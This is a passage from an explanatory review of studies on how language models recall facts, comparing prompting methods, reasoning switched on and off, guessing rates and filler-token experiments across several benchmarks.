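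Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found mostly the opposite. People who hear "The movie is good" often infer that it is not excellent, although it could be. Cho tested Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models on 60 word pairs such as good and excellent, with 100 sentences for each pair. To measure probabilities, Cho compared how likely the models were to continue with "The movie is not excellent" or "The movie is excellent". Cho also asked the models either whether one could conclude from "The movie is good" that the movie is not excellent, or which of the two continuations one could conclude. In nearly all conditions, the models favored the usual human inference more often in their answers than in their probabilities.

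These results are compatible because the probabilities measure different things in the two studies. Grammatical sentences are more common in writing than ungrammatical ones, so a sentence's probability is closely related to whether it is grammatical. But speakers usually leave unsaid what their listeners will infer, so "The movie is not excellent" may be an unlikely next sentence even for a model that draws the inference. It is also one word longer than the alternative, which tends to lower its total probability.

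Cho's scores for the prompts also need some caution. They measure how often a model prefers the inferred reading, not factual accuracy. When the prompt offered both readings, the inferred one was always option 1, so a model that habitually answered "1" would score close to 100%. Some of the Qwen2 models came close to that. Hu and Levy avoided this problem by averaging over both orders.

For factual recall, probabilities are most useful when the answer is a natural continuation, as "Florence" is after "Dante was born in". Neither study tested factual recall or today's leading models. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for its chat models. Developers now train models extensively to answer questions, which has probably narrowed the gap that Hu and Levy found.

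### Supplying facts or examples first

A prompt can also give the model useful information before it answers. In *Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge*, Yu, An and Schubert (2024) got this information from the model itself. One instance of the model receives the question and writes down relevant facts. The user then sends these facts to a second instance, along with the question.

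They wrote 100 questions about what objects are made of, such as whether a trash can or a war flag is less likely to share a material with dental braces (the answer is the war flag). They also took 200 questions from each of three published tests of everyday knowledge. The table shows average accuracy for three open models with 14 to 35 billion weights.

| Method | Materials (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) | StrategyQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
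|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 58.7 | 76.7 | 70.8 | 85.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65.3 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 80.2 |
| Facts and answer from one instance, one prompt | 65.7 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Facts from one instance, answer from another | 67.7 | 79.8 | 77.8 | 85.8 |

Most of the improvement over a direct question comes from writing the facts down. Using a second instance adds at most two points, or up to 6 answers out of 300 on the materials questions and about 11 out of 600 on StrategyQA. Differences that small could be due to chance. On OpenBookQA, the full method ties with the direct question.

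The advantage over step-by-step reasoning is larger, about five points on each published test. Part of it comes from fewer non-answers. On StrategyQA, one of the three models gave no definite answer to 12 questions with step-by-step reasoning, but to only 3 with the prepared facts. This could explain up to 1.5 points of the difference in the average.

The method is close to reasoning because the model writes intermediate text before its final answer, but the prompt asks for facts instead of steps. The materials questions also require inference, since the model probably hasn't stored a comparison between war flags and dental braces. Models with 7 to 8 billion weights barely beat random guessing on these questions even when Yu and colleagues gave them the relevant materials. Those models couldn't use the facts, so helping them recall more would have made little difference.

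Inoshita (2026), in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, asked for associated examples instead of facts. The task is to guess a person's nationality from their name, with 99 possible nationalities and 7,534 names in the test. Two prompts each ask GPT-4.1-mini for up to four real people with the same or a similar name, one for public figures in general and one for athletes and entertainers. The most common nationality among them becomes the answer. If the model can't think of anyone, which happens for 17–18% of names, it predicts the nationality directly. Inoshita compared this with reasoning, with a majority vote over five attempts, and with reflection, all on the same model:

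| Method | 99 nationalities (%) | 14 regions (%) | 6 continents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 70.9 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Majority vote | 76.3 | 71.0 | 82.4 |
| Reflection | 77.6 | 75.1 | 84.7 |
| Associated examples | 81.7 | 85.7 | 91.3 |

In a separate run, removing the examples reduced accuracy on nationalities from 81.4% to 75.0%. The remaining prompt was essentially a direct question, and it still did better than reasoning. Inoshita argues that models recall concrete cases more reliably than they apply abstract rules, such as the rule that names ending in "-ovich" are Slavic. Reflection beat reasoning by 6.7 points but the prompt without examples by only 2.6, so much of its lead over reasoning may not come from the review.

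The lead on regions is less convincing. Reasoning and reflection both scored lower on 14 regions than on 99 nationalities, although anyone who knows the nationality can look up the region. A likely reason is that the models grouped countries differently from Inoshita, whose "Northern Europe" contains a single nationality. Some errors on nationalities are debatable too, such as answering "British" for someone listed as Welsh.

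A name doesn't determine a nationality, so most of these answers are guesses from general patterns, even if the model recalls real people to make them. The prompts also accept people with exactly the same name, so if a name in the test belongs to someone famous, the model may recall that person. The method doesn't check that the people it counts exist.

### Expert personas

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) finds that giving a model an expert role, such as "You are an expert historian", consistently makes it worse at retrieving knowledge from training, for example on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Prompting guides often recommend such personas, but the paper recommends avoiding them for questions of this kind. The personas did help models follow a required format, respond safely and write answers that people prefer.

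This split may explain why expert personas have a good reputation. An answer in an expert's style can read better and still be less accurate. The persona specifies a style but contains no information about, say, the tenth king of Nepal. Political personas differ because they can change which claims a model makes in response to an open-ended request.

### What rewording can do for current models

The evidence on rewording is mixed for newer models. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that specific kinds of paraphrase, such as changes to the forms of words, significantly improved results in many models. The improvements held after controlling for prompt length, vocabulary variety and similarity to training data. But these tests covered a range of tasks. On closed-book questions, Calderon and colleagues found that rephrasing made no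 significant difference on their question set, WikiProfile.

A plausible explanation is that rewording helps mainly when a model can't easily tell what the prompt asks for. BERT often had this problem, and the prompt "affiliated with the y religion" elicited almost no correct answers from it. Current models rarely misinterpret a short factual question, so making one clearer helps little. Careful wording is still useful with these models to remove ambiguity, specify the form of the answer and permit "I don't know" as an answer.

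Rewording a question alone also gives the model no text of its own to use in answering. The prompts that helped most with newer models had the model write out relevant facts or similar cases first, so that it could draw on them in its answer.

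## Comparisons with reasoning switched on and off

Researchers measure how much reasoning helps by asking a model the same factual questions with and without it. A higher score with reasoning could come from recall, inference or luck, so it helps to check separately which facts are stored in the model's weights.

### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile to make that check. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. Gemini-2.5-Pro selected facts whose answers a reader couldn't easily guess from the preceding text. It then wrote the questions and used Google Search to weed out any with more than one possible answer. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again:

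| Task | What the model receives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name | Encoding |
| Question in context | The same passage, then a question asking for the bassist's name | Encoding |
| Direct question, in two wordings | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again? | Knowledge |
| Reverse question, in two wordings | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again? | Knowledge |
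| Multiple choice, four versions | Each direct and reverse question with four possible answers | Recognition |

Each of the 13 models answered every question eight times in each mode. If c of the answers to question q are correct and i are incorrect, the question's grade is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

Abstentions and partly correct answers don't count. A fact is *encoded* if the grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks. It is *known* if the grade exceeds 0.5 on all four knowledge questions. The encoding tasks always run without reasoning, because a model that reasons might infer the answer from other facts. The knowledge questions run in both modes, which gives five profiles:

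- **Direct recall:** The fact is encoded, and the model knows it without reasoning.
- **Recall with reasoning:** The fact is encoded, but the model knows it only with reasoning.
- **Recall failure:** The fact is encoded, but the model doesn't know it in either mode.
- **Encoding failure:** The fact is neither encoded nor known.
- **Inference without encoding:** The fact is not encoded, but the model knows it with reasoning.

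The last profile could also include encoded facts that both encoding tasks missed. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the models.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with reasoning | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 14.0 | 3.2 |
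| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma3-1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed, encode 98% and 95% of the facts. Without reasoning, 26% and 34% of all facts are encoded but not recalled. With reasoning, these shares fall to 11% and 12%. The lower figures slightly overstate the benefit of reasoning, because a fact that a model knows only without reasoning still counts as direct recall. Calderon and colleagues note that some facts become unknown when reasoning is on.

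Larger models mostly store more facts. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. Missing facts therefore explain few of the best models' errors on this test.

### Does reasoning recover only what is stored?

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovers 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model doesn't know directly. For facts that are not encoded, Calderon and colleagues give two ranges, 5–15% and 5–20%. Dividing the shares in their full results gives about 4% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 19% for GPT-5-mini, so the wider range fits better.

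The best models are poorly suited to this comparison because they have so few unencoded facts. Gemini-3-Pro has about 40, of which reasoning recovered about six. GPT-5-mini has about 360, of which reasoning recovered nearly 70, or about 19%, compared with 52% of its encoded but unrecalled facts. The difference is still large, and recall is a natural explanation for it, especially since the questions don't require several steps of deduction.

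But the two groups of facts also differ in difficulty. An encoded fact can miss the "known" standard because of one failed question out of four, so a small improvement is enough to recover it. The model couldn't produce an unencoded fact even when given the source passage. A modest general improvement in answers would therefore recover more encoded facts than unencoded ones. Calderon and colleagues add that inference would also favor encoded facts to some extent, since a model that lacks a fact probably lacks related facts too.

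These comparisons can rule out with more confidence the explanation that reasoning only makes answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often among eight. If that were all it did, models would not become consistently correct. Reasoning raised both the share of questions with at least one correct answer and the share with nearly all answers correct in models trained to reason. In the Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights, which reasoned only because the prompt asked them to, more questions had at least one correct answer, but fewer had nearly all answers correct. GPT-4.1, also prompted, improved modestly on both measures. Training to reason may therefore matter more than the extra text, although these model families differ in many other ways.

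### How much of the gap comes from the test itself

The standard for encoding is much easier to meet than the standard for knowledge. If every question about every fact had an independent 90% chance of passing, with or without the source passage, 99% of facts would count as encoded (1 − 0.1²) and 66% as known (0.9⁴). This 33-point gap would appear even though the model was equally good at every task. Real questions about the same fact tend to pass or fail together, so the actual effect is smaller.

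GPT-5 knows 65% of its encoded facts if it must pass all four questions, but 83% if it must pass only the two direct ones. The unrecalled share falls from 35% to 17%, so roughly half of the gap comes from including the reverse questions. Including them is reasonable, since someone who knows who founded a band should be able to name the band when told the founder. But the encoding tasks never ask for the band's name, so they can't show that a model has stored the fact in a form that would let it answer the reverse question.

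The source passages, which have a median length of 100 words, are a separate problem because they narrow down the possible answers, although they never contain the answer itself. The Love and Money passage, for example, gives the city, the year, the style of music and the names of the other three members. Some "encoded" facts may be good guesses from such clues. Gemma3-1B passes an encoding task for only 14% of facts, so a weak model can rarely guess the answer from the passage, but a stronger model could guess better. A cleaner control would use articles written after a model's training ended, where any success would have to come from the passage.

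Calderon and colleagues tested several of their other choices:

- They raised the threshold from 0.5 to as much as 0.99. Encoding in the best models stayed nearly complete, and reasoning was still necessary for more than 10% of facts.
- They handled abstentions and partly correct answers in three different ways, with nearly the same results.
- They resampled the answers and found that with eight per question, the share of questions that pass is stable to within about half a point.
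- They repeated the comparison of direct and reverse questions on all facts, encoded or not, and within each type of answer. Reverse questions remained harder.

The result at 0.99 is the most useful of these because it shows that the high encoding rates don't depend on a lenient threshold. The checks all keep the passage, and they keep the rule that encoding requires one success while knowledge requires four. So the gap seems to exist, but its size depends heavily on the definition of knowing.

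Faulty questions could also widen the gap, since one bad question out of four makes a fact look unknown. The researchers manually checked 237 facts for which every leading model had failed at least one question, and removed 43. They found three errors in a further sample of 50 facts that three of four models got wrong, so bad questions probably account for little of the gap.

### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues estimated how well known a fact is from the number of visits to its Wikipedia page. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. The gap in recall was about four times the gap in encoding, and 10 of the 13 models showed a similar pattern. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that models fail on obscure facts because they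 never stored them.

With reasoning switched on, Gemini-3-Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest. That is true of the gain in points, but rare facts also leave more room for improvement. Missed rare facts were still harder to recover than missed popular ones. Reasoning recovered 55% of the rare facts that the model had missed and 73% of the popular ones.

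### The reversal curse

A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A, a failure known as the reversal curse. In WikiProfile, it affects every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it. Reasoning reduced the difference from 9 points to 2.

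On multiple-choice questions the disadvantage disappeared. Nine models did better on the reverse versions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. Another explanation is that the options include "Love and Money", so the model can start from the band and check whether Bobby Paterson was its bassist. That check uses the fact in its original direction.

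Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, found reasoning that works in this way. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented celebrities, so they knew exactly which facts it had encountered and in which direction. The experiment had three stages:

1. The model learned 120 names and descriptions. For 60 of the people, it saw only the direction from name to description. It also practiced producing random names from the list, to make sure that it could generate all of them.
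2. The researchers trained the model to reason about such facts, using sample reasoning traces and then rewards for correct answers. They used 30 of the 60 people for this stage.
3. They gave the model descriptions of the other 30 people and asked for their names.

Without reasoning, the model failed completely, even with 16 attempts per question. With reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. When asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken, it went one at a time through the people it had learned about. It recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect and Tessa Montgomery a hoverboard racer, and rejected both because neither was a diver. Each step went from name to description, the direction in which the model had learned these facts.

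This procedure answers a reverse question by recalling facts only in the direction the model learned them. It can fail because the model never generates the right name, or because it recalls a description incorrectly when checking a candidate. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed low. The model did much better when the prompt included the whole training set, so its difficulty was in using facts from its weights. Real facts may be easier to reverse, because a band and its bassist can appear in either order across many documents and other clues narrow down the candidates. That would help explain why GPT-5 nearly closed its gap while this model remained far behind.

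Another test in the same study gives clear evidence of inference. The model learned facts about made-up categories, equivalent to "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded". The researchers then asked for conclusions that no training document stated, such as that dogs are warm-blooded, so the model couldn't simply recall them. With reasoning, it did about as well as when it had all the documents in the prompt, and much better than a version that had received similar rewards but couldn't reason. It also succeeded on a second set of categories that the researchers had left out of the reasoning training.

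### Better reasoning about facts

Developers mostly train reasoning on mathematics and programming, where they can check answers automatically. Such training may not produce the best kind of reasoning for recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested this on closed-book questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, which is drawn from real Google searches. They compared no reasoning, ordinary reasoning, and reasoning with the added instruction to "think step-by-step". A second model extracted one answer from each response, and that answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer.

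| Model | TriviaQA: off (%) | On (%) | On, with instruction (%) | Natural Questions: off (%) | On (%) | On, with instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 | 60.1 | 61.2 | 24.6 | 30.7 | 32.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 | 55.1 | 56.1 | 23.1 | 28.0 | 28.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 90.8 | 91.5 | – | 57.0 | 58.1 |

Switching reasoning off lowered the three open models' scores by 6.9 points on average. The smallest model lost less than a point, which makes sense if it has few stored facts for reasoning to recover. Ma and Hewitt switched reasoning off by forcing the models to begin with an empty reasoning trace. This format may have been rare in the models' training, which could explain some of the drop.

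The added instruction raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. Four of the eight improvements were statistically significant, three on TriviaQA and one on Natural Questions. On mathematics problems, the instruction slightly lowered the scores of the three open models. Ma and Hewitt take these results as a sign that, by default, models don't reason about facts as well as they could.

They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA. The model received the full reward for an answer that exactly matched the reference, half for one that contained it, and a small penalty for the wrong format. Its score rose by 9.9 points on TriviaQA, 4.2 on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. On SimpleQA it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Exact matches on TriviaQA rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that increase must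 come from learning to give short answers in the expected form.

It is less clear that the model learned to reason better. Its traces grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement when they read them. On many questions that only the trained model got right, it simply named the correct answer earlier. Ma and Hewitt suggest that any text that brings out the fact may be useful, even if a reader can't see why. But the reward never penalized a wrong answer more than an abstention, so training could also have taught the model to guess more often or more plausibly. The model barely improved on SimpleQA, which suggests that it gained little access to obscure facts.

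### Longer reasoning and more wrong answers

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested whether more reasoning helps further, running 14 models at several lengths of reasoning. Depending on the model, they raised its effort level, gave it a larger budget of reasoning tokens, or added the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, and 824 from FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts (for example, which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died). They told most of the models to answer only if they were sure.

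Accuracy hardly changed for most models when they reasoned more. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort and was no more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, partly because the smaller budget often cut them off before they had finished. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

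Wrong answers often increased with more reasoning. On SimpleQA, the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Two models, Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, made fewer errors with more reasoning, but mostly because they declined to answer more often. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini stopped getting wrong, it declined to answer 93% and answered 7% correctly.

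A trace from gpt-oss-20b shows how reasoning can turn a model's guess into a confident answer. Asked for the year of an award, the model considered a few possibilities at low effort and abstained. At high effort it proposed 2005 as a possibility, referred to a CV and a website it could not consult, and ended up "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

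They also report that wrong final answers first appear 46% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a longer trace would lower the percentage even if the model settled on the answer no sooner. An answer proposed after 100 tokens is halfway through a 200-token trace but a tenth of the way through a 1,000-token trace.

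To explain the flat accuracy, Zhao and colleagues combine the data-processing inequality with Fano's inequality, which turns a limit on information into a limit on accuracy. If a question has m equally likely answers and the model holds I bits of information about the right one, then

Pr(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

Here an abstention counts as an error. A birthday has 365 possible values, so log₂ m is about 8.5. To be right 90% of the time, a model must hold at least 6.7 bits of information about the date, however long it reasons. The bound is loose, since for a model with no information it gives a minimum error rate of 88%, while blind guessing is wrong 99.7% of the time.

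The theorem doesn't determine whether a given question requires more information or more computation. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with 200 questions that normally require long web searches. Without a search tool, GPT-5-mini's accuracy stayed the same with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and its rate of wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. With a search tool, additional computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. WikiProfile suggests that additional computation also helps the best models recall many Wikipedia facts without search, because their weights already hold the information.

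### Better recall or more guessing

These results are compatible with the benefits that Calderon and colleagues found, because lengthening a reasoning trace is a different change from adding one. Zhao and colleagues also compared reasoning with no reasoning, using low effort or a small budget for most models. The table shows their SimpleQA results for four models. The abstentions and the last column are calculated from their figures for correct and wrong answers.

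| Model | Reasoning | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Not attempted (%) | Correct among attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Off | 20.1 | 24.5 | 55.4 | 45 |
| GPT-5 | On | 41.4 | 14.9 | 43.7 | 74 |
| GPT-5-mini | Off | 15.0 | 82.4 | 2.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | On | 22.1 | 40.6 | 37.3 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6 | 29.1 | 58.3 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 22.4 | 48.1 | 29.5 | 32 |
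| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8 | 77.1 | 19.1 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3 | 30.0 | 66.7 | 10 |

With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 gave twice as many correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Guessing more often can't explain both changes, so its answers became more reliable. It used an average of only 477 reasoning tokens, which suggests a short trace brings most of the benefit on such questions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy also rose, by 9.8 points, but its wrong answers rose by 19 points. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, its score would fall from about −17 to −26 per hundred questions. About a third of its additional answers were correct, which is too many for blind guesses at names and dates. The totals don't show whether the model recalled new facts with reasoning or already had these answers without reasoning but declined to give them.

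Qwen3-8B recalled no more with reasoning than without it. Its rate of wrong answers fell by 47 points because it abstained far more often, which is useful to a reader. On FRAMES, however, reasoning raised its accuracy from 8.3% to 17.0% and GPT-5's from 14.6% to 64.9%. FRAMES questions require a model to combine facts, so reasoning can help even when simpler questions would have elicited the same facts.

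Changes in guessing affect WikiProfile less, because its grades leave out abstentions. A model that starts answering questions it used to decline raises its grade only if the new answers are right more often than the old ones. The improvements on WikiProfile are therefore better evidence of recall than a rise in plain accuracy. Zhao and colleagues recommend always reporting accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions together.

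### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis tracks guessing in newly released models with a test called AA-Omniscience. The original version, described in Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics from fields such as law, health and software engineering. At the test's launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy.

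Artificial Analysis defines its "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, so "guessing rate" is a clearer name. In late 2026 the lowest rates were 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. OpenAI's models had much higher rates. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher than Sol's.

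These differences don't show what reasoning does, because the models also differ in size, training data and how their developers trained them to handle uncertainty. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both reasoned at maximum effort, so something else must be the main cause of the drop from 92% to 51%. A model also doesn't need much knowledge to have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a guessing rate of only 8%, and in an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, a model with about a billion weights and no reasoning had the lowest rate, 1%. The rates also cover different questions, because each leaves out the ones that the model got right.

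Comparing one model at several effort levels is more informative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the current version, answers 77%, 78% and 79% of questions correctly at its three highest levels. Its net scores, which subtract wrong answers from correct ones, are 64, 65 and 67, so it gives about 12 or 13 wrong answers per hundred questions at each level. More reasoning slightly raised its accuracy without adding errors, but the model still guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly.

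Applying the same formula to the SimpleQA results from Zhao and colleagues shows that reasoning can raise or lower a model's guessing rate by tens of points. Switching it on lowered GPT-5-mini's rate from 97% to 52% and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 33% to 62%.

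## Experiments that replace the reasoning text

With reasoning switched on, a model does more computation, can draw on the facts in its trace, and answers in a mode that its developers may have trained more heavily. To separate these effects, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning trace with other text and had the model answer from that. Most of their questions ask for a single fact, with nothing to work out step by step, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help.

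### Answers that direct questions rarely reach

Before replacing any reasoning text, they measured how much reasoning helps. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with or without reasoning, on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. The second set has 250 questions each about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. Each model answered every question 100 times with reasoning on and 100 times with it off.

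Pass@k was higher with reasoning for all three models on both sets, and the gap often widened as k grew. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, the two curves should converge at large k, as they mostly did after the extra training by Yang and colleagues. More varied guessing could also raise pass@100, but it is a poor explanation for the gain on EntityQuestions, where a model is unlikely to guess the right name by luck. So reasoning probably brings out answers that the models would almost never give directly.

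Reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k on SimpleQA Verified, the most striking result, but part of that gain may come from the sampling settings, which were more restrictive with reasoning off.

To summarize a whole curve in one number, Gekhman and colleagues define the effectiveness of reasoning as

Ω = Σₖ k · (ONₖ − OFFₖ) / OFFₖ ÷ Σₖ k

Here ONₖ and OFFₖ are pass@k with reasoning on and off, and k runs from 1 to 100. Ω weights the relative improvement at each k in proportion to k, because it is meant to capture whether the model can produce a correct answer at all. The first ten values of k get about 1% of the total weight and the values from 71 to 100 get just over half, so Ω is nearly irrelevant to someone who wants only one answer.

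Dividing by the score without reasoning also affects comparisons between models. An improvement of 10 points counts as 50% if the model started at 20%, but only as 20% if it started at 50%. This may partly explain why Gekhman and colleagues found a higher Ω for weaker models and on SimpleQA Verified, the harder set.

They also checked whether reasoning helps more with complicated questions. SimpleQA Verified labels the questions that require reasoning or several steps, and Ω was no higher for these than for the rest. There were few such questions, so the estimates are rough. On *ListQA* (2026), a test whose answers are lists of facts, reasoning consistently improved scores more on simple questions than on complex ones. But reasoning more than quadrupled GPT-5's accuracy on FRAMES, where every question combines several facts. Together, these results suggest that reasoning can help even when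 there are no steps to work through, but they don't show that steps are irrelevant.

Reasoning also does not help every model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning on factual questions. Accuracy was higher with reasoning in 18 pairs. The changes ranged from −11.0 to +17.3 points and averaged +2.3. The paper attributes the drops largely to models declining to answer more often. The benefit disappeared on the hardest questions, as one would expect if the models had never stored those facts.

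*Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models often write out some reasoning before the answer even when reasoning is switched off, especially on open-ended questions. This would make on/off comparisons understate what reasoning adds.

### Filler in place of reasoning

Gekhman and colleagues ran the replacement experiments only on Gemini-2.5-Flash because of the cost. The table shows what the model's context contained, besides the question, when it wrote its final answer.

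| Condition | Reasoning mode | Text before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Off | None |
| Full reasoning | On | The model's own trace |
| Filler | On | "Let me think." repeated to the length of the original trace |
| Single phrase | On | "Let me think." once |
| Facts as trace | On | A list of facts taken from the original trace |
| Facts in prompt | Off | The same list, as additional context |

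Compared with asking the question directly, filler raised single-answer accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The filler contains no information about the question, so the improvement can't come from anything the model wrote.

However, the improvement could come from the reasoning mode itself. If the model's training included more examples with reasoning than without, the model might answer better with reasoning switched on. The single phrase controls for this because it uses the same mode and words as the long filler and differs only in length. The long filler did consistently better, so the number of tokens also matters.

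When the researchers varied the length of the filler, its benefit on SimpleQA Verified grew up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length did as well as real reasoning.

One of their examples is the year in which Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 when asked directly and 2018, the correct year, when it reasoned first. Its reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search that it couldn't carry out. The model also answered 2018 with long filler, but it was wrong with the single phrase. The example illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence by itself, because a model unsure between two neighboring years will often switch between them by chance.

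Meaningless filler text can help because the network processes every filler token through all its layers, with access to the question and the earlier filler. The model can then use the results of all this processing when it answers. Filler lets the model do more computation in parallel, but not in a longer sequence of steps, because a filler token, unlike a written intermediate result, does not depend on what the model has computed.

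*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) formally distinguishes what a model can compute with filler from what it can compute with written reasoning. Without intermediate text, a transformer, the network design behind language models, can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by fixed-depth circuits that run many operations in parallel. Adding any reasonable amount of filler keeps the model within that class, though it probably lets the model solve more of the problems there. With a long enough written chain of reasoning, the model can solve problems outside TC⁰. Filler might therefore help a model compare several candidate answers at once, but it shouldn't help it follow a long chain of dependent facts.

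### How much of the improvement filler recovers

The paper's accuracies with full reasoning and with filler may not be directly comparable, so any estimate of the share of the benefit that comes from computation alone is uncertain. The accuracies with full reasoning, 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, cover only 975 and 961 questions, because they come from an experiment that had to drop the others. The filler figures appear to cover all 1,000. Taken at face value, the figures would mean that filler recovers 77% of the improvement on SimpleQA Verified and 87% on EntityQuestions.

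Because some questions were dropped, the share of the improvement that filler recovers is known only as a range. On SimpleQA Verified, it is 62% if full reasoning got all the dropped questions right and 85% if it got them all wrong. On EntityQuestions, it is at least 75%, with an upper limit above 100%. These figures are therefore too imprecise to show any advantage of real reasoning on a single answer, but the pass@k curves do show an advantage.

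Filler therefore accounts for most of the improvement in ordinary accuracy, at least for this model. Part of the improvement attributed to filler may come from the reasoning mode, because the comparison with a direct question doesn't control for it.

### Filler experiments before and since

Earlier researchers had mostly found that filler doesn't help. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced the reasoning of an Anthropic model with strings of dots on eight multiple-choice tests. Accuracy didn't rise on any of them and fell slightly on some. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, also found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

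Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that the network design does not impose this limit. They trained a tiny model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, where each item is a short row of digits and each digit's sum wraps around at 10. With lists of twelve items, the model was right 100% of the time with dots before the answer and 66% of the time without them, which is close to guessing. But it learned to use the dots only when its training also included worked solutions whose steps could run in parallel.

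Later models benefit from filler without such training. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that filler improved question answering and mathematics in models of various sizes, and that smaller models improved more.

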